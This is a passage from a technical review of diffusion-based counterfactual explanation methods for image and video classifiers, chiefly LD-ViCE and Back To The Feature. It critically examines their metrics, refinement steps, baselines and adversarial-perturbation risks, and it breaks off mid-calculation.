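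In *CoLa-DCE*, Motzkus and colleagues restrict LDCE by letting only a few of the classifier's internal channels contribute to the gradient, and they show the user example pictures of what each channel responds to. With 20 channels of a ResNet-18, the flip rate was 85%, compared with 96% for unrestricted LDCE on the same target classes. Those were classes that the classifier already represented as similar to the picture. When target classes were instead chosen by the similarity of their names, LDCE's flip rate was only 85%, so flip rates depend a good deal on how the target classes are chosen.

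Motzkus and colleagues lift their restriction for the last 50 steps. They report that this improves the flip rate without visibly changing the content. They think these steps refine the picture, for example by completing edges. But an adversarial perturbation would also improve the flip rate without a visible change in content.

### Optimising the generator's inputs

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) optimises the generator's inputs, such as the starting noise and the numerical form of the prompt, instead of adjusting each denoising step. The classifier receives the finished picture, and its gradient passes back through the whole generation process. Every candidate is therefore an ordinary output of the generator, which makes it harder for the optimisation to add a faint pattern.

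The method needs neither a robust classifier nor a dataset-specific diffusion model. In a user study, people rated its images as more realistic than DVCE's and better at showing the features of the target class. Because a text-to-image model shapes the images alongside the target classifier, it may add details that don't affect the classifier's output.

### Restricting the change to a region

Another way to prevent unnecessary changes is to limit where the image can change. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) do this with ECED, the method they present in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*. ECED computes a heat map of the pixels that supported the original class, selects the strongest area, and sets the classifier's gradient to zero everywhere else. In their main example, it turns an Egyptian cat into a Persian cat by giving it longer, fluffier fur.

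Inside the selected area, a text prompt naming the target class steers the denoising directly, unlike in LDCE. A generator with the prompt "Persian cat" would probably draw long fur whatever the classifier relied on, so long fur in the example is weak evidence that the classifier relied on it. The method also selects the area using the evidence for the original class, so the area may not include an empty part of the picture where the target class requires something, such as a pole beside a long jumper.

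Newer methods update the editable area as the image is generated. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) does this with masks derived from the classifier's gradients. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a heat map for the target class, recomputed at every step, and copies all pixels outside the final area from the original. It allows changes in the top 5% of pixels for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for ImageNet, plus a margin. The researchers chose these limits, so the size of the edit is partly their decision and not a finding about the classifier.

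CLEAR also reduces conflicts between the classifier and the generator. It uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction from the current mixture towards a clean picture. If the classifier's push has a component that points against this velocity, CLEAR weakens that component in proportion to the conflict and leaves the rest unchanged. For smiles, keeping the whole component gave an FID of 4.47. Removing it gave 3.66 but lowered the flip rate to 95.6%. Weakening it gave 2.18 and a flip rate of 99.6%.

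### Image methods in 2026

Zeng and colleagues compare most of these methods on adding or removing a smile in high-resolution portraits and on turning sorrels (reddish-brown horses) into zebras and back. Their comparison includes RCSB, another region-constrained method, which Sobieski and colleagues published in 2025.

| Method | Smile: FID | Smile: flip rate (%) | Smile: correlation difference | Horse/zebra: FID | Horse/zebra: flip rate (%) |
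|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME, Jeanneret and colleagues | 18.1 | 97.0 | 1.82 | 222.9 | 0.0 |
| DVCE, Augustin and colleagues | – | – | – | 33.1 | 57.8 |
| LDCE with text, Schrodi and colleagues | 13.6 | – | 1.68 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| ECED, Luu and colleagues | 7.56 | – | 5.08 | 33.0 | 98.0 |
| RCSB, Sobieski and colleagues | 3.04 | 98.9 | 3.22 | 8.0 | 94.7 |
| *MaskDiME* | 2.51 | 99.4 | 2.67 | 32.5 | 99.7 |
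| CLEAR, Zeng and colleagues | 2.18 | 99.6 | 2.28 | 24.3 | 99.9 |

The horse and zebra figures for ECED are from the version with the better FID. DiME works on faces but flipped no labels between horse and zebra. RCSB made by far the most realistic horses and zebras, although CLEAR and MaskDiME flipped more labels. CLEAR was the fastest of the methods that Zeng and colleagues timed on smiles, 58 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME.

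The middle column is the most relevant to explanation. Jeanneret and colleagues introduced correlation difference to test whether a method reveals subtle correlations a classifier has learned. It measures how far the changes in a face's other attributes depart from how those attributes normally vary together, and lower is better. In the table, LDCE and DiME have the worst FID for smiles but the best correlation difference.

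This makes sense if a classifier reacts to more than the mouth, because a method that leaves most of the face untouched can't show that makeup, for example, also affects the smile score. The measure isn't conclusive, since a generator could do well on it by reproducing correlations that the classifier ignores. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the smallest and most realistic edit is the best explanation.

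*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the generator even more control. The method builds a layer of named concepts into the generator, and the user switches on a concept such as "smiling". The classifier's gradient only marks where the picture may change. The flip rate was 98% for smiles but 1.3% for beards on women, a rare combination in CelebA. A latent-space version of DVCE reached 75% for beards on women.

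They regard this as a strength because the generator doesn't produce implausible pictures. But it is a serious drawback for explanation, since nobody can find out how a classifier responds to a bearded woman if the generator can't produce a picture of one. Spyrou and colleagues had the same problem in video editing and got around it by leaving gender out of the prompt.

### Why a half-noised start preserves layout

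Many of these methods start from a partly noised version of the original, so that the result stays close to it. DiME starts at step 60 of 200 and DVCE at step 100 of 200, while CLEAR starts from a mixture of 60% original latent and 40% noise.

Noise hides fine detail much sooner than layout. Suppose a single bright pixel in an animal's fur differs from its surroundings by 0.3, on a scale where full-strength noise has a standard deviation of 1. At ᾱ_t = 0.25, this difference is halved to 0.15, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.87 hides it. The contrast of a bright patch of 16 by 16 pixels also falls from 0.3 to 0.15, but averaging over the patch's 256 pixels cuts the noise to 0.87/16, or about 0.05, so the contrast is still almost three times the noise. The denoiser can therefore recover the layout and has to generate only the detail.

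Schrodi and colleagues found that blobs and shapes appear in the early steps and textures in the later ones, so a method that starts halfway also skips much of the stage in which guidance can most easily change the layout.

The usual image tests don't reveal this limitation. Besides horses and zebras, Zeng and colleagues use cougars and cheetahs, and Persian and Egyptian cats. The animals in each pair differ mostly in their coats, so a method can do well by changing the fur without moving the animal.

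Video makes the limitation much more serious. A moving shape covers many pixels in every frame, and its position in one frame indicates where it should be in neighbouring frames, so its path can survive even more noise than a patch in a still image. Guidance that tries to reverse the movement has to redraw the shape in nearly every frame while the mixture keeps pulling the denoiser back to the old path. More noise would weaken this pull, but enough noise to erase the old path would also erase most of the scene that the counterfactual is supposed to preserve. Wang and colleagues later tested guidance on this kind of moving shape.

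## Varshney et al. 2025: guiding a video generator with the classifier

LD-ViCE (Latent Diffusion for Video Counterfactual Explanations) applies classifier guidance to video. Varshney and colleagues adapted it from an image method they published in 2024. To their knowledge, it is the first latent diffusion method to explain video models by using the target model to steer generation. LD-ViCE therefore produces different videos for different target models, unlike the heart cascades.

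The paper has several versions. Version 4 contains the main results. An earlier version, with slightly different scores, compares many settings of the method, which helps in interpreting those results.

### One round of guidance

The generator is CogVideoX, a text-to-video diffusion model that works in latent space. Its encoder E compresses the original clip x, and LD-ViCE adds noise to the result:

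$$z_T=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,E(x)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\;\varepsilon.$$

LD-ViCE then repeats four operations until the noise is gone:

1. The denoiser predicts the noise in the current latent z_t. Subtracting all of it at once gives an estimate of the clean latent, v_t. Subtracting one step's worth gives a slightly less noisy latent, z̃_{t−1}.
2. The decoder D turns v_t into an ordinary video.
3. The target model f processes this video, and a loss L measures how far its output is from the target y′.
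4. The gradient of the loss shifts the less noisy latent, which becomes the input to the next round:

$$z_{t-1}=\tilde z_{t-1}-\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\nabla_{v_t}\Bigl[\lambda_c\,L\bigl(f(D(v_t)),\,y'\bigr)\Bigr].$$

After the last round, the decoder turns z₀ into the counterfactual video.

Suppose the target model predicts an ejection fraction of 60% from the decoded clip, and the user asked for 40%. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each number in the latent to lower the prediction, and operation 4 moves the latent slightly in that direction. The denoiser starts the next round from the shifted latent. It may turn a crude change into plausible movement, or it may partly undo the change.

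As with DVCE, the target model receives an estimate of the clean input instead of the noisy input. The gradient passes back through the target model and the decoder but skips the denoiser, which saves memory.

The square root in front of the gradient shrinks as the noise disappears. It equals 1 when ᾱ_t is 0.5, about 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.10 at 0.99. Guidance is therefore strongest while the denoiser can still correct a bad change. It is weak but still active at the end, when a faint adversarial pattern would pass almost unchanged into the finished video.

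Varshney and colleagues want the smallest change that alters the decision, but their loop never measures distance from the original clip. The result stays close only because generation starts from a partly noised version of that clip. The number of steps T controls both how much noise is added and how many times the target model guides the generation.

The earlier version shows how much these settings matter. On heart ultrasound, with 5 steps and weak guidance, the target model's reading differed from the requested ejection fraction by an average of 5.07 points. With 15 steps and guidance three times as strong, the average difference was 0.50 points. SSIM, which measures structural similarity to the original, fell only from 0.78 to 0.75. This tenfold drop in error with little further structural change is a first hint that some of the effective changes may be hard to see.

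### Access to the gradients

LD-ViCE needs the target model's weights, because operation 4 uses the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input. Varshney and colleagues call their target models black boxes and leave the weights unchanged, but a black box usually means a model that one can query without seeing inside it, and LD-ViCE can't explain such a model. A company could use LD-ViCE on its own ultrasound model, but a hospital that only uploads clips to the company's server and gets a number back couldn't.

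Raw gradients also tend to produce adversarial perturbations, as they did with still images. The earlier version tests SmoothGrad as a remedy. SmoothGrad makes ten copies of the decoded video, adds random noise to each, computes a gradient for each noisy copy and averages the ten gradients. Averaging should mostly cancel out patterns that work only on one exact arrangement of pixels.

SmoothGrad barely changed the scores. For ultrasound, the average error was 0.49 points with the raw gradient and 0.50 with SmoothGrad. For faces, the flip rate was 98.6% with the raw gradient and 98.4% with SmoothGrad. But SmoothGrad removed visible noise that the raw gradient left in the example ultrasound videos. It also raised the time per ultrasound video from 6 to 23 seconds.

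This evidence does not fully support the paper's claim that SmoothGrad prevents adversarial artifacts. The videos look cleaner, but they could still contain patterns too faint to see.

### Restoring the original pixels

A clip that goes through the encoder, diffusion model and decoder comes out slightly different even without guidance. These differences are unrelated to the target model's decision, so LD-ViCE includes a refinement step to remove them.

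It first denoises the same noisy latent z_T again with the guidance switched off. A fixed random seed and a deterministic sampler keep this reference video x_den aligned with the counterfactual x_cf. For every pixel in every frame, the method then adds up the differences in the three colour values and compares the sum with a threshold τ:

$$M=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \sum_{c=1}^{3}\bigl|x_{\mathrm{cf},c}-x_{\mathrm{den},c}\bigr|>\tau\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

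Where M is 1, the counterfactual's pixel stays. Everywhere else, the pixel from the original clip replaces it:

$$x_{\text{refined}}=M\odot x_{\mathrm{cf}}+(1-M)\odot x.$$

The method finds the differences by comparing two generated videos, but fills the gaps from a third video that never went through the generator. This makes the refined clip look very much like the original, but it also makes the results harder to interpret.

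### Three target models

Varshney and colleagues tried LD-ViCE on three kinds of video:

| Dataset | Output | Target model | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNet-Dynamic, heart ultrasound | Ejection fraction | A 3D convolutional network | 1,288 videos |
| FERV39k, facial expressions | 7 emotions | S2D, a transformer for still faces with added layers for time | 7,847 videos |
| Something-Something V2, actions with objects | 174 actions | VideoMAE-Base, a video transformer | Selected examples |

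Each clip has 16 frames and lasts two seconds. Varshney et al. used publicly released models for the two classifiers. They trained the ultrasound model themselves because Reynaud and colleagues hadn't published the weights for theirs.

Varshney et al. also fine-tuned CogVideoX separately on each dataset for 50 epochs, using captions made from each clip's correct label and any other information the dataset recorded about it. When LD-ViCE generates a counterfactual, the text prompt contains the target class or value.

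Version 4 reports these scores for the two larger tests:

| | Ultrasound: average error (points) | Faces: flip rate | Faces: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LD-ViCE | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| LD-ViCE after refinement | 3.07 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

Generating a video took 7 seconds.

### Heart ultrasound and the borrowed baselines

An average error of 0.29 points looks extraordinary beside the figures that version 4 copies from earlier papers: 15.7 for D'ARTAGNAN and between 3.77 and 9.65 for the three diffusion cascades. But those tests differed from this one in almost every respect:

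| | D'ARTAGNAN | Diffusion cascades | LD-ViCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested value | Random | Random, from 15% to 85% | Derived from the model's reading of the original clip |
| Videos per request | Best of 100 | Best of 3 | One |
| Measuring model | Its own regressor | A regressor for 64 frames | The target model, for 16 frames |
| Measuring model's role in generation | Trains the generator | None | Guides every step |

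In the earlier version of the LD-ViCE paper, Varshney and colleagues acknowledged that the requested values differed, so they recomputed the scores of the one-stage cascade. The best of three videos then missed the requested value by 4.68 points on average, less than half of the 9.65 that Reynaud and colleagues had published. Most of this baseline's apparent weakness therefore came from the test conditions.

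The R² values and errors in the earlier version imply that the requested values had a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with about 20 in the cascades' own test. A generator that ignored every request and always produced an average heart would therefore have a much smaller error in Varshney and colleagues' test than in the cascades' test.

LD-ViCE still has a much lower error when the conditions match. When allowed only one video per request, the one-stage cascade had an average error of 7.89 points, compared with 0.50 for LD-ViCE with SmoothGrad. LD-ViCE is also faster on the same processor. The published time of 62 seconds for the one-stage cascade comes from an RTX A5000, but on an A100, Varshney and colleagues measured 42 seconds for the cascade and 6 for LD-ViCE with the raw gradient.

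The low error shows that the search works, but not that the generated hearts are right. LD-ViCE adjusts each video until the target model gives the requested reading, and the test then uses the same model to measure the result. An adversarial perturbation would also pass this test. The cascades never had access to the measuring model's gradient, so the comparison favors LD-ViCE.

The target model can't measure real hearts anywhere near this precisely either. The 64-frame regressor that Reynaud and colleagues trained has an R² of 0.81 on real clips, so its typical error is about 44% of the natural spread in ejection fraction. A generated heart that such a model scores within 0.29 points of the requested value could be several points off by a cardiologist's measurement. That is acceptable in an explanation, which is supposed to describe the model, not the patient. But someone has to look at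 the videos to find out whether the heart's movement changed in a way that makes medical sense. Varshney and colleagues leave this expert validation to future work.

### What changed in the faces

The facial expressions are easier to judge because anyone can look at them. For each clip, Varshney and colleagues picked the target emotion at random from the six the classifier hadn't predicted. The "angry" counterfactuals have furrowed brows, tight lips and tense eyes. The "happy" ones have raised cheeks and upturned mouth corners. The "sad" ones have lowered mouth corners, slight tension in the chin, and redness around the eyes and nose.

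The appendix shows 14 original clips, two for each emotion, along with versions of each clip edited to show the other six emotions. The edits clearly depend on the target class, whereas Kanehira and colleagues' masking test couldn't establish that their tubes did.

The redness of the nose is probably the most informative detail. A person asked to describe a sad face would mention the mouth before the colour of the nose, so the redness could be a cue that the classifier learned from clips of people crying. It could also come from CogVideoX, which Varshney and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same sad faces. One could test whether the classifier uses this cue by reddening the noses in ordinary clips with an image editor and checking whether the probability of "sad" goes up.

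All of these features are visible in a single frame. Varshney and colleagues describe them as facial dynamics, and a mouth that turns down does have to do so consistently over 16 frames. But they describe no feature that depends on the order of the frames, such as a smile that fades instead of growing. The results therefore don't show whether LD-ViCE could reveal that a classifier relies on such a feature.

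Before refinement, maps of the difference between the original and the counterfactual show faint changes across the whole frame, including on a microphone. Version 4 adds maps for clips that went through the generator without guidance, and these also show diffuse changes. The generator itself therefore caused at least some of the changes on the microphone. After refinement, the remaining changes are mostly around the eyes, brows, cheeks and mouth.

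### Faint changes or encoder error

Refinement eliminated about a fifth of LD-ViCE's flips on faces and raised its average error on ultrasound from 0.29 to 3.07 points. This is probably because refinement removed differences that were too small to notice but still affected the classifier's answer. If so, a viewer who looks only at the mouth and eyebrows misses part of the reason for the flip.

The earlier version shows the loss growing with the threshold. These are its scores for faces:

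| Threshold | Flip rate | SSIM | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 0.984 | 0.846 | 4.1 | 29.2 |
| 0.03 | 0.977 | 0.862 | 12.3 | 81.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| 0.07 | 0.914 | 0.910 | 11.5 | 55.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.814 | 0.934 | 9.1 | 35.7 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a threshold of 0.10 across three colours is about 8 brightness levels out of 255 for each colour. Few viewers would notice that difference in a single pixel. On ultrasound, a threshold of only 0.03, or between 2 and 3 levels per colour, raised the average error from 0.50 to 2.78 points.

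Every refinement threshold made FID and FVD worse than no refinement, and the lowest nearly tripled FVD. This is probably because refinement puts pixels from the original clip next to pixels from the decoder, which have a slightly different texture. Varshney and colleagues write that higher thresholds improve all the measures of visual quality, which is roughly true if one compares the thresholds only with one another. The rise in SSIM is almost automatic, since a high enough threshold would return the original clip.

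After refinement, the larger differences were enough to change the label in about four out of five clips, which is a good result for the method. Many of the clips that reverted may have only just crossed the boundary between two emotions, so losing a little evidence undid the flip. The reverted clips therefore don't show that a fifth of the classifier's evidence is invisible.

A slight reddening of the whole nose changes each pixel very little, but a viewer notices it because it covers a large area. Refinement could remove this kind of meaningful change and keep scattered dots that are strong but meaningless.

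A more serious problem is that when refinement removes the faint changes made by the guidance, it also removes encoder and decoder errors, because the replacement pixels come from the untouched original. The ultrasound model is sensitive to these errors, since its accuracy drops on clips that have only been encoded and decoded.

Suppose the model outputs 60% for an original clip but only 56% after encoding and decoding. The user asks for 40%, and guidance lowers the output from 56% to 40%. Refinement then restores the original pixels in most of the picture, which brings back 3 of the 4 points lost in encoding and raises the output to 43%. The 3-point error in this example comes entirely from reversing that loss, but it could be mistaken for a sign that faint changes carried part of the decision.

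Filling the gaps with pixels from the unguided video x_den, instead of original pixels, could separate the effect of encoder error from that of the faint changes made by guidance. Encoder error would then stay the same everywhere, and only the faint changes would disappear. If the flip rate still fell by a fifth, losing those changes would be responsible. The method already produces x_den to compute the mask, so the experiment would need almost no extra computation.

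Encoder error also affects the unrefined videos. Guidance starts from a clip for which the ultrasound model already gives a different output than for the original, so some of the changes may only compensate for the encoder's error. A user should therefore compare the counterfactual with the unguided video rather than the original footage. Ultrasound is probably hard to encode because it has a fine random grain that compression could easily remove.

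### A generator without fine-tuning or a prompt

Version 4 also tests LD-ViCE without fine-tuning CogVideoX and without giving it a text prompt. The scores are about as good either way.

Running the method without a prompt addresses one of the main doubts about it, that the prompt might shape the face more than the classifier does. Without a prompt, only the target model's gradient can steer the generator toward a particular emotion. If the flip rate stays high, the gradient must be causing most of the flips.

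It also reduces the work of using LD-ViCE, because someone with a trained classifier wouldn't first need to collect thousands of similar clips and adapt a large video model to them.

However, this result raises a question about what the generator contributes. The argument for using a diffusion model is that it has learned what real footage looks like, so it can turn the classifier's crude guidance into plausible changes. A general video model without fine-tuning should have learned much less about heart ultrasound than one trained on thousands of ultrasound clips. If the scores don't fall without that training, either LD-ViCE hardly uses what the generator learns from it or the scores don't measure its effect.

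Both could be true. The clip's anatomy and style come mainly from the partly noised original, and the gradient supplies the rest. SSIM and the error in the target model's output can't distinguish a plausible weak heartbeat from a normal one with a suitable pattern added. A cardiologist comparing videos from the two generators might see a difference that these scores don't capture.

### Breaks and overflows

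The action videos are the most demanding test, because many classes in Something-Something V2 differ only in how an action ends. Varshney and colleagues selected two pairs of classes. They set out to turn "bending something so that it deforms" into "bending something until it breaks", and "pouring something into something" into the same action "until it overflows". They report no flip rate for these pairs.

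LD-ViCE changed the right part of the picture in both cases, but it didn't reliably produce the event. In one of version 4's examples, a straw visibly breaks in the last frames. In another, the fold only becomes brighter and more deformed, which the caption calls a potential break. In the pouring clips, the container looks fuller, but no liquid runs over the edge. The classifier still often assigned the videos to the target class with high confidence.

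The classifier may have learned a shortcut. In real clips of something overflowing, the container first fills to the brim, while many ordinary pouring clips probably stop well before that. A classifier could therefore tell the two classes apart fairly well from the level of the liquid, without learning to recognise a spill. If so, the counterfactual is a very good explanation, because it shows that the classifier can predict overflowing without a spill, which a video with a convincing spill would have hidden.

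The other explanation is that the search found an adversarial perturbation. VideoMAE-Base isn't a robust classifier, and nothing in the loop ensures that the visible changes caused the flip. A faint pattern elsewhere might have caused it, and the fuller container might be incidental. The loss of flips after refinement on faces makes this explanation more plausible, although encoder error prevents a firm conclusion from that result.

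Varshney and colleagues suspect a shortcut, in which "the model may rely on dataset biases" or on cues from the background and context "to trigger the classifier". It is unclear whether "the model" is the classifier or the generator. They also blame the large variety of objects and actions and the complicated timing. A background shortcut fits poorly with their difference maps, in which the refined changes are concentrated where the hands and objects meet. A shortcut in the action itself, such as the level of the liquid, would fit better.

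Starting from a partly noised version of the original clip preserves its layout, which probably contributed under either explanation. A spill needs liquid on a table that is dry throughout the original clip, and a break needs two separate pieces where the original has one. The gradient can much more easily raise the level of the liquid, brighten a fold or add a faint pattern, and any of these changes is enough if it makes the classifier predict the target class.

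Real footage could help decide between the two explanations. One could film someone filling a glass to the brim without spilling, and someone bending a straw sharply without breaking it. If VideoMAE-Base labels these clips "overflows" and "breaks", it has learned the shortcut that the generated videos suggest. If it labels them correctly, the visible changes in the generated videos probably didn't change its prediction.

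## Wang et al. 2025: searching for a different continuation

LD-ViCE couldn't reliably make a straw break or a liquid spill, probably in part because it starts from a partly noised copy of the original clip, which preserves the old movement along with the scene. Wang and colleagues separate the movement from the scene with Back To The Feature (BTTF), a method published at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026. It keeps the first frame of the clip and searches for a different continuation that the target classifier assigns to the target class.

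In one example, the original clip shows a person waving, and the target class is "taking a selfie". BTTF generates a video in which the same person starts in the same position in the same room and then does something else.

### One first frame, many videos

The generator is Wan-I2V, an image-to-video diffusion model that works in latent space. It receives the first frame in two forms. CLIP turns the frame into features that describe its content, which the denoiser uses at every step. The encoder also compresses the frame, padded with blank frames to the length of the clip, into a latent block that the denoiser receives alongside the noise throughout denoising. Together, the features and the latent block provide information about who is in the room, what the room looks like and where the camera is.

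The rest of the video depends on the starting noise z_T, a large block of random numbers. The sampler is deterministic, so with the first frame and the prompt fixed, each z_T produces exactly one video. One z_T might make the person wave and another might make them step aside. BTTF finds a counterfactual video by searching for a z_T that produces one.

Because BTTF starts from pure noise and recovers the scene from the first frame, it can discard the old movement without losing the scene.

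Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein had already optimised the starting noise for still images in DiG-IN, along with a text prompt that initially named the target class. Wang and colleagues object that what the generator has learned about the class then influences the image. BTTF therefore uses one neutral prompt for a whole dataset. For the moving shapes, the prompt is "This is a synthetic video", both for fine-tuning the generator and for generating counterfactuals.

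### Reproducing the original clip

A random z_T gives a random continuation, which may differ from the original in many ways that don't matter to the classifier. BTTF's first stage, inversion, therefore looks for noise that reproduces the original clip. The encoder turns that clip into a latent z_i, the denoiser turns z_T into a clean latent ẑ₀, and gradient descent adjusts z_T to minimise

$$\mathcal L_I=\lVert \hat z_0-z_i\rVert_1,$$

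the sum of the absolute differences between the two latents. The generator's weights don't change. For faces, this stage consists of 40 updates.

Inversion uses a single denoising step, which is fast but crude. The second stage gradually increases the number to 15, and the same noise can produce a different video when the number of steps changes. Noise that roughly reproduces the clip in one step may therefore not do so in 15, and Wang and colleagues don't report how close the 15-step result is to the clip. Running the inverted noise through all 15 steps before the second stage would show this and provide an unguided reference video, like the one LD-ViCE uses in its refinement step.

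The target classifier plays no part in inversion, although the abstract of *Back to the Feature* says that this classifier alone guides both stages. The abstract's claim is true only in the narrower sense that BTTF uses no second classifier and no prompt that names the target class.

### Reaching the target class

The second stage keeps adjusting the same noise. Each update has four parts:

1. The denoiser turns z_T into a clean latent ẑ₀ in n steps.
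2. The decoder turns ẑ₀ into a video x̂_c.
3. The target classifier returns its probabilities for this video.
4. The gradient of a loss passes back through the classifier, the decoder and all n denoising steps, and the optimiser changes z_T slightly.

The loss is

$$\mathcal L_C=-\log p_c+\lambda\,\mathcal L_S,$$

where p_c is the probability that the classifier gives the target class. The first term equals 4.6 when p_c is 0.01 and 0.02 when it is 0.98. The second term is a style penalty:

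$$\mathcal L_S=\frac{1}{N_f\,C^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N_f}\bigl\lVert G(\hat x_{c,n})-G(x_{i,n})\bigr\rVert_F^2 .$$

Here x_i is the original clip, N_f is the number of frames, n now counts frames, and C is 3, for the three colour channels. The Gram matrix G of a frame is a 3 × 3 table. Each entry is found by multiplying two channels, such as red and green, pixel by pixel and adding up the products. Wang and colleagues chose this penalty because it doesn't depend on where things are in the frame, so an object can move without raising the loss.

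The penalty is looser than the word "style" suggests, because the table contains only six different numbers, which stay the same when the pixels are shuffled. The penalty can keep colours and brightness steady, but it can't detect a deformed hand. It penalises colour changes heavily because λ is 100,000. If G averages over pixels with values between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.01 in every entry adds 10 to the loss, more than twice what the first term contributes at a target probability of 0.01.

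Neither term measures distance from the original clip, unlike the second term in Wachter and colleagues' objective. Only the first frame, the colour penalty and the starting point from inversion keep BTTF's counterfactual close to the original.

The search also continues after the label flips, because the published algorithm always completes every update. In the four examples in Wang and colleagues' supplement, the target class ends up with a probability of 0.98 or 1. Such videos are probably easier for a viewer to interpret than borderline cases, but they may contain more change than was needed to flip the label.

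### Two hours per video

A gradient tends to fade as it passes back through many denoising steps to z_T. Wang and colleagues therefore begin the second stage with one denoising step and add steps one at a time, up to 15, with 100 updates at each number of steps. They also write each step as a small correction to the current latent, which gives the gradient a more direct route.

This adds up to 15 × 100 = 1,500 updates. An update with n steps runs the denoiser n times, so the total is

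$$100\,(1+2+\dots+15)=12{,}000$$

runs, plus at most 40 for inversion and 15 for the final video. Using 15 steps from the start would take 22,500 runs for the same number of updates, so the gradual increase saves almost half.

The gradient also has to pass back through all of these runs. To fit this into memory, Wang and colleagues use gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recomputes them when calculating the gradient. All this helps explain why a four-second video takes about two hours on an A100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, an average of 0.6 seconds per run, including the decoder and the classifier.

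LD-ViCE, by comparison, takes 7 seconds for a two-second clip. Explaining a hundred decisions with BTTF would take one processor more than eight days, which makes it hard to check whether a pattern in a few counterfactuals holds in general. Like LD-ViCE, BTTF needs access to the target classifier's gradients, although a diagram in the paper labels the classifier a black box.

### Three target classifiers

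Wang and colleagues trained M-swin on Shape-Moving, E-swin on MEAD (acted emotions), and A-swinR on NTU RGB+D (human actions).

| Classifier | Task | Input | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-swin | Direction of a moving shape, 4 classes | 32 frames of 224 × 224 | 100.0% | 28.8% |
| E-swin | Emotion of a face, 8 classes | 16 frames of 512 × 512 | 98.9% | 0% |
| A-swinR | Human action, 60 classes | 16 frames of 448 × 448 | 54.2% | 35.8% |

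Robust accuracy is the share of clips that the classifier still labels correctly after an adversarial attack. The attack takes ten gradient steps and can change the clip by a Euclidean distance of at most 20. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit corresponds to a typical change of one to three brightness levels out of 255. The limit is the same for all three classifiers even though their clips differ in size, so their robust accuracies are only roughly comparable.

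Of the three classifiers, only A-swinR was trained on attacked clips as well, a method called adversarial training. E-swin is the harder test for BTTF because the attack changes its prediction on practically every clip, so following its gradient should produce only faint patterns. BTTF still produced visible changes of expression, turning one "neutral" clip into separate videos of fear, contempt and disgust. Its flip rate for E-swin was 0.99, although a plain adversarial attack does even better on the standard measures.

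The visible expressions suggest that searching through starting noise makes adversarial perturbations less likely, as with DiG-IN. Faint adversarial patterns are still possible, since z_T has a great many values to adjust and the generator might reproduce such a pattern along with the expression.

For E-swin, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on CelebV-Text, a larger collection of face videos, so it didn't learn expressions from the clips used to train the classifier. For the shapes and actions, they fine-tuned it on the classifier's own training set, so any pattern in that footage could show up in the counterfactuals through the generator as well as the classifier.

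### The ablations

To show what inversion contributes, Wang and colleagues turned a clip of someone saluting into "cheer". With inversion, the person raises both arms on the spot, but without it, the person steps to the right first. A-swinR gave "cheer" a probability of 0.98 in both cases, so the sidestep evidently wasn't needed. A viewer who saw only the video made without inversion might conclude that the classifier associates cheering with stepping sideways.

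Removing the style penalty badly degraded the video. This is a little surprising, because the penalty controls only six numbers per frame. Perhaps without it the search pushes colours and brightness far outside the normal range, where the generator and decoder no longer work properly.

Each ablation consists of one example, with no scores over a test set. BTTF starts from random noise, so even without inversion, another random start might have produced a cheer with no sidestep. Repeating the search ten times with inversion and ten times without it would show how often inversion changes the result, and would take about 40 hours of computing.

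### The moving shapes

Shape-Moving is the clearest test of whether a method can change an order-dependent feature. Wang and colleagues compared BTTF with three versions of classifier guidance. CG-Frame edits each frame separately. CG-Video-Mid uses the video classifier's gradient and starts from a half-noised clip. CG-Video uses the same gradient but starts from pure noise.

| Method | Flip rate | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | FVD |
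|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Frame | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 160.5 | 2,072 |
| CG-Video-Mid | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 145.2 | 1,796 |
| CG-Video | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 68.0 | 682 |
| BTTF | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 27.5 | 250 |

BTTF's videos look much more like real Shape-Moving clips than the other methods' videos do, according to FID and FVD, the only two measures on which it leads outright. It ties with CG-Video-Mid on SSIM but has a worse LPIPS, and its flip rate is lower than that of both methods that use video gradients. Wang and colleagues overstate the result when they write that BTTF "clearly outperforms CG variants across most metrics".

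CG-Frame's flip rate of 0.28 is barely above the 0.25 expected from picking one of four labels at random. CG-Video-Mid flips every label while staying closest to the original. However, its half-noised start should preserve the shape's old path, and M-swin is easy to fool (its robust accuracy is 28.8%), so many of these flips may be adversarial.

The table can't settle this, because none of the five measures records which way the shape moves. The published examples do show BTTF turning a downward movement into movements to the left, upwards and to the right. On this dataset, direction would be simple to measure without a classifier, by locating the shape in the first and last frames. Doing this for the whole test would show how many of the 97% of flips have the correct movement, and whether any of the guided videos do.

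The strength of guidance also matters, but Wang and colleagues don't report it. Both versions with video gradients flip every label, so weaker guidance might have produced cleaner videos while leaving a few labels unchanged.

They also switched off inversion for this dataset, so the comparison doesn't test the stage meant to keep counterfactuals close to the original. They don't say why, but it's probably because noise that reproduces a downward movement is a poor starting point for an upward one.

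Without inversion, the search begins from random noise, and a much simpler method becomes possible. The first frame doesn't reveal the direction, and the training set contains equally many clips of each. A generator that has learned this dataset well should therefore move the shape in each direction about a quarter of the time. One could draw new noise until M-swin returned the target class. At least one of twelve draws would succeed with probability

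$$1-0.75^{12}\approx0.97,$$

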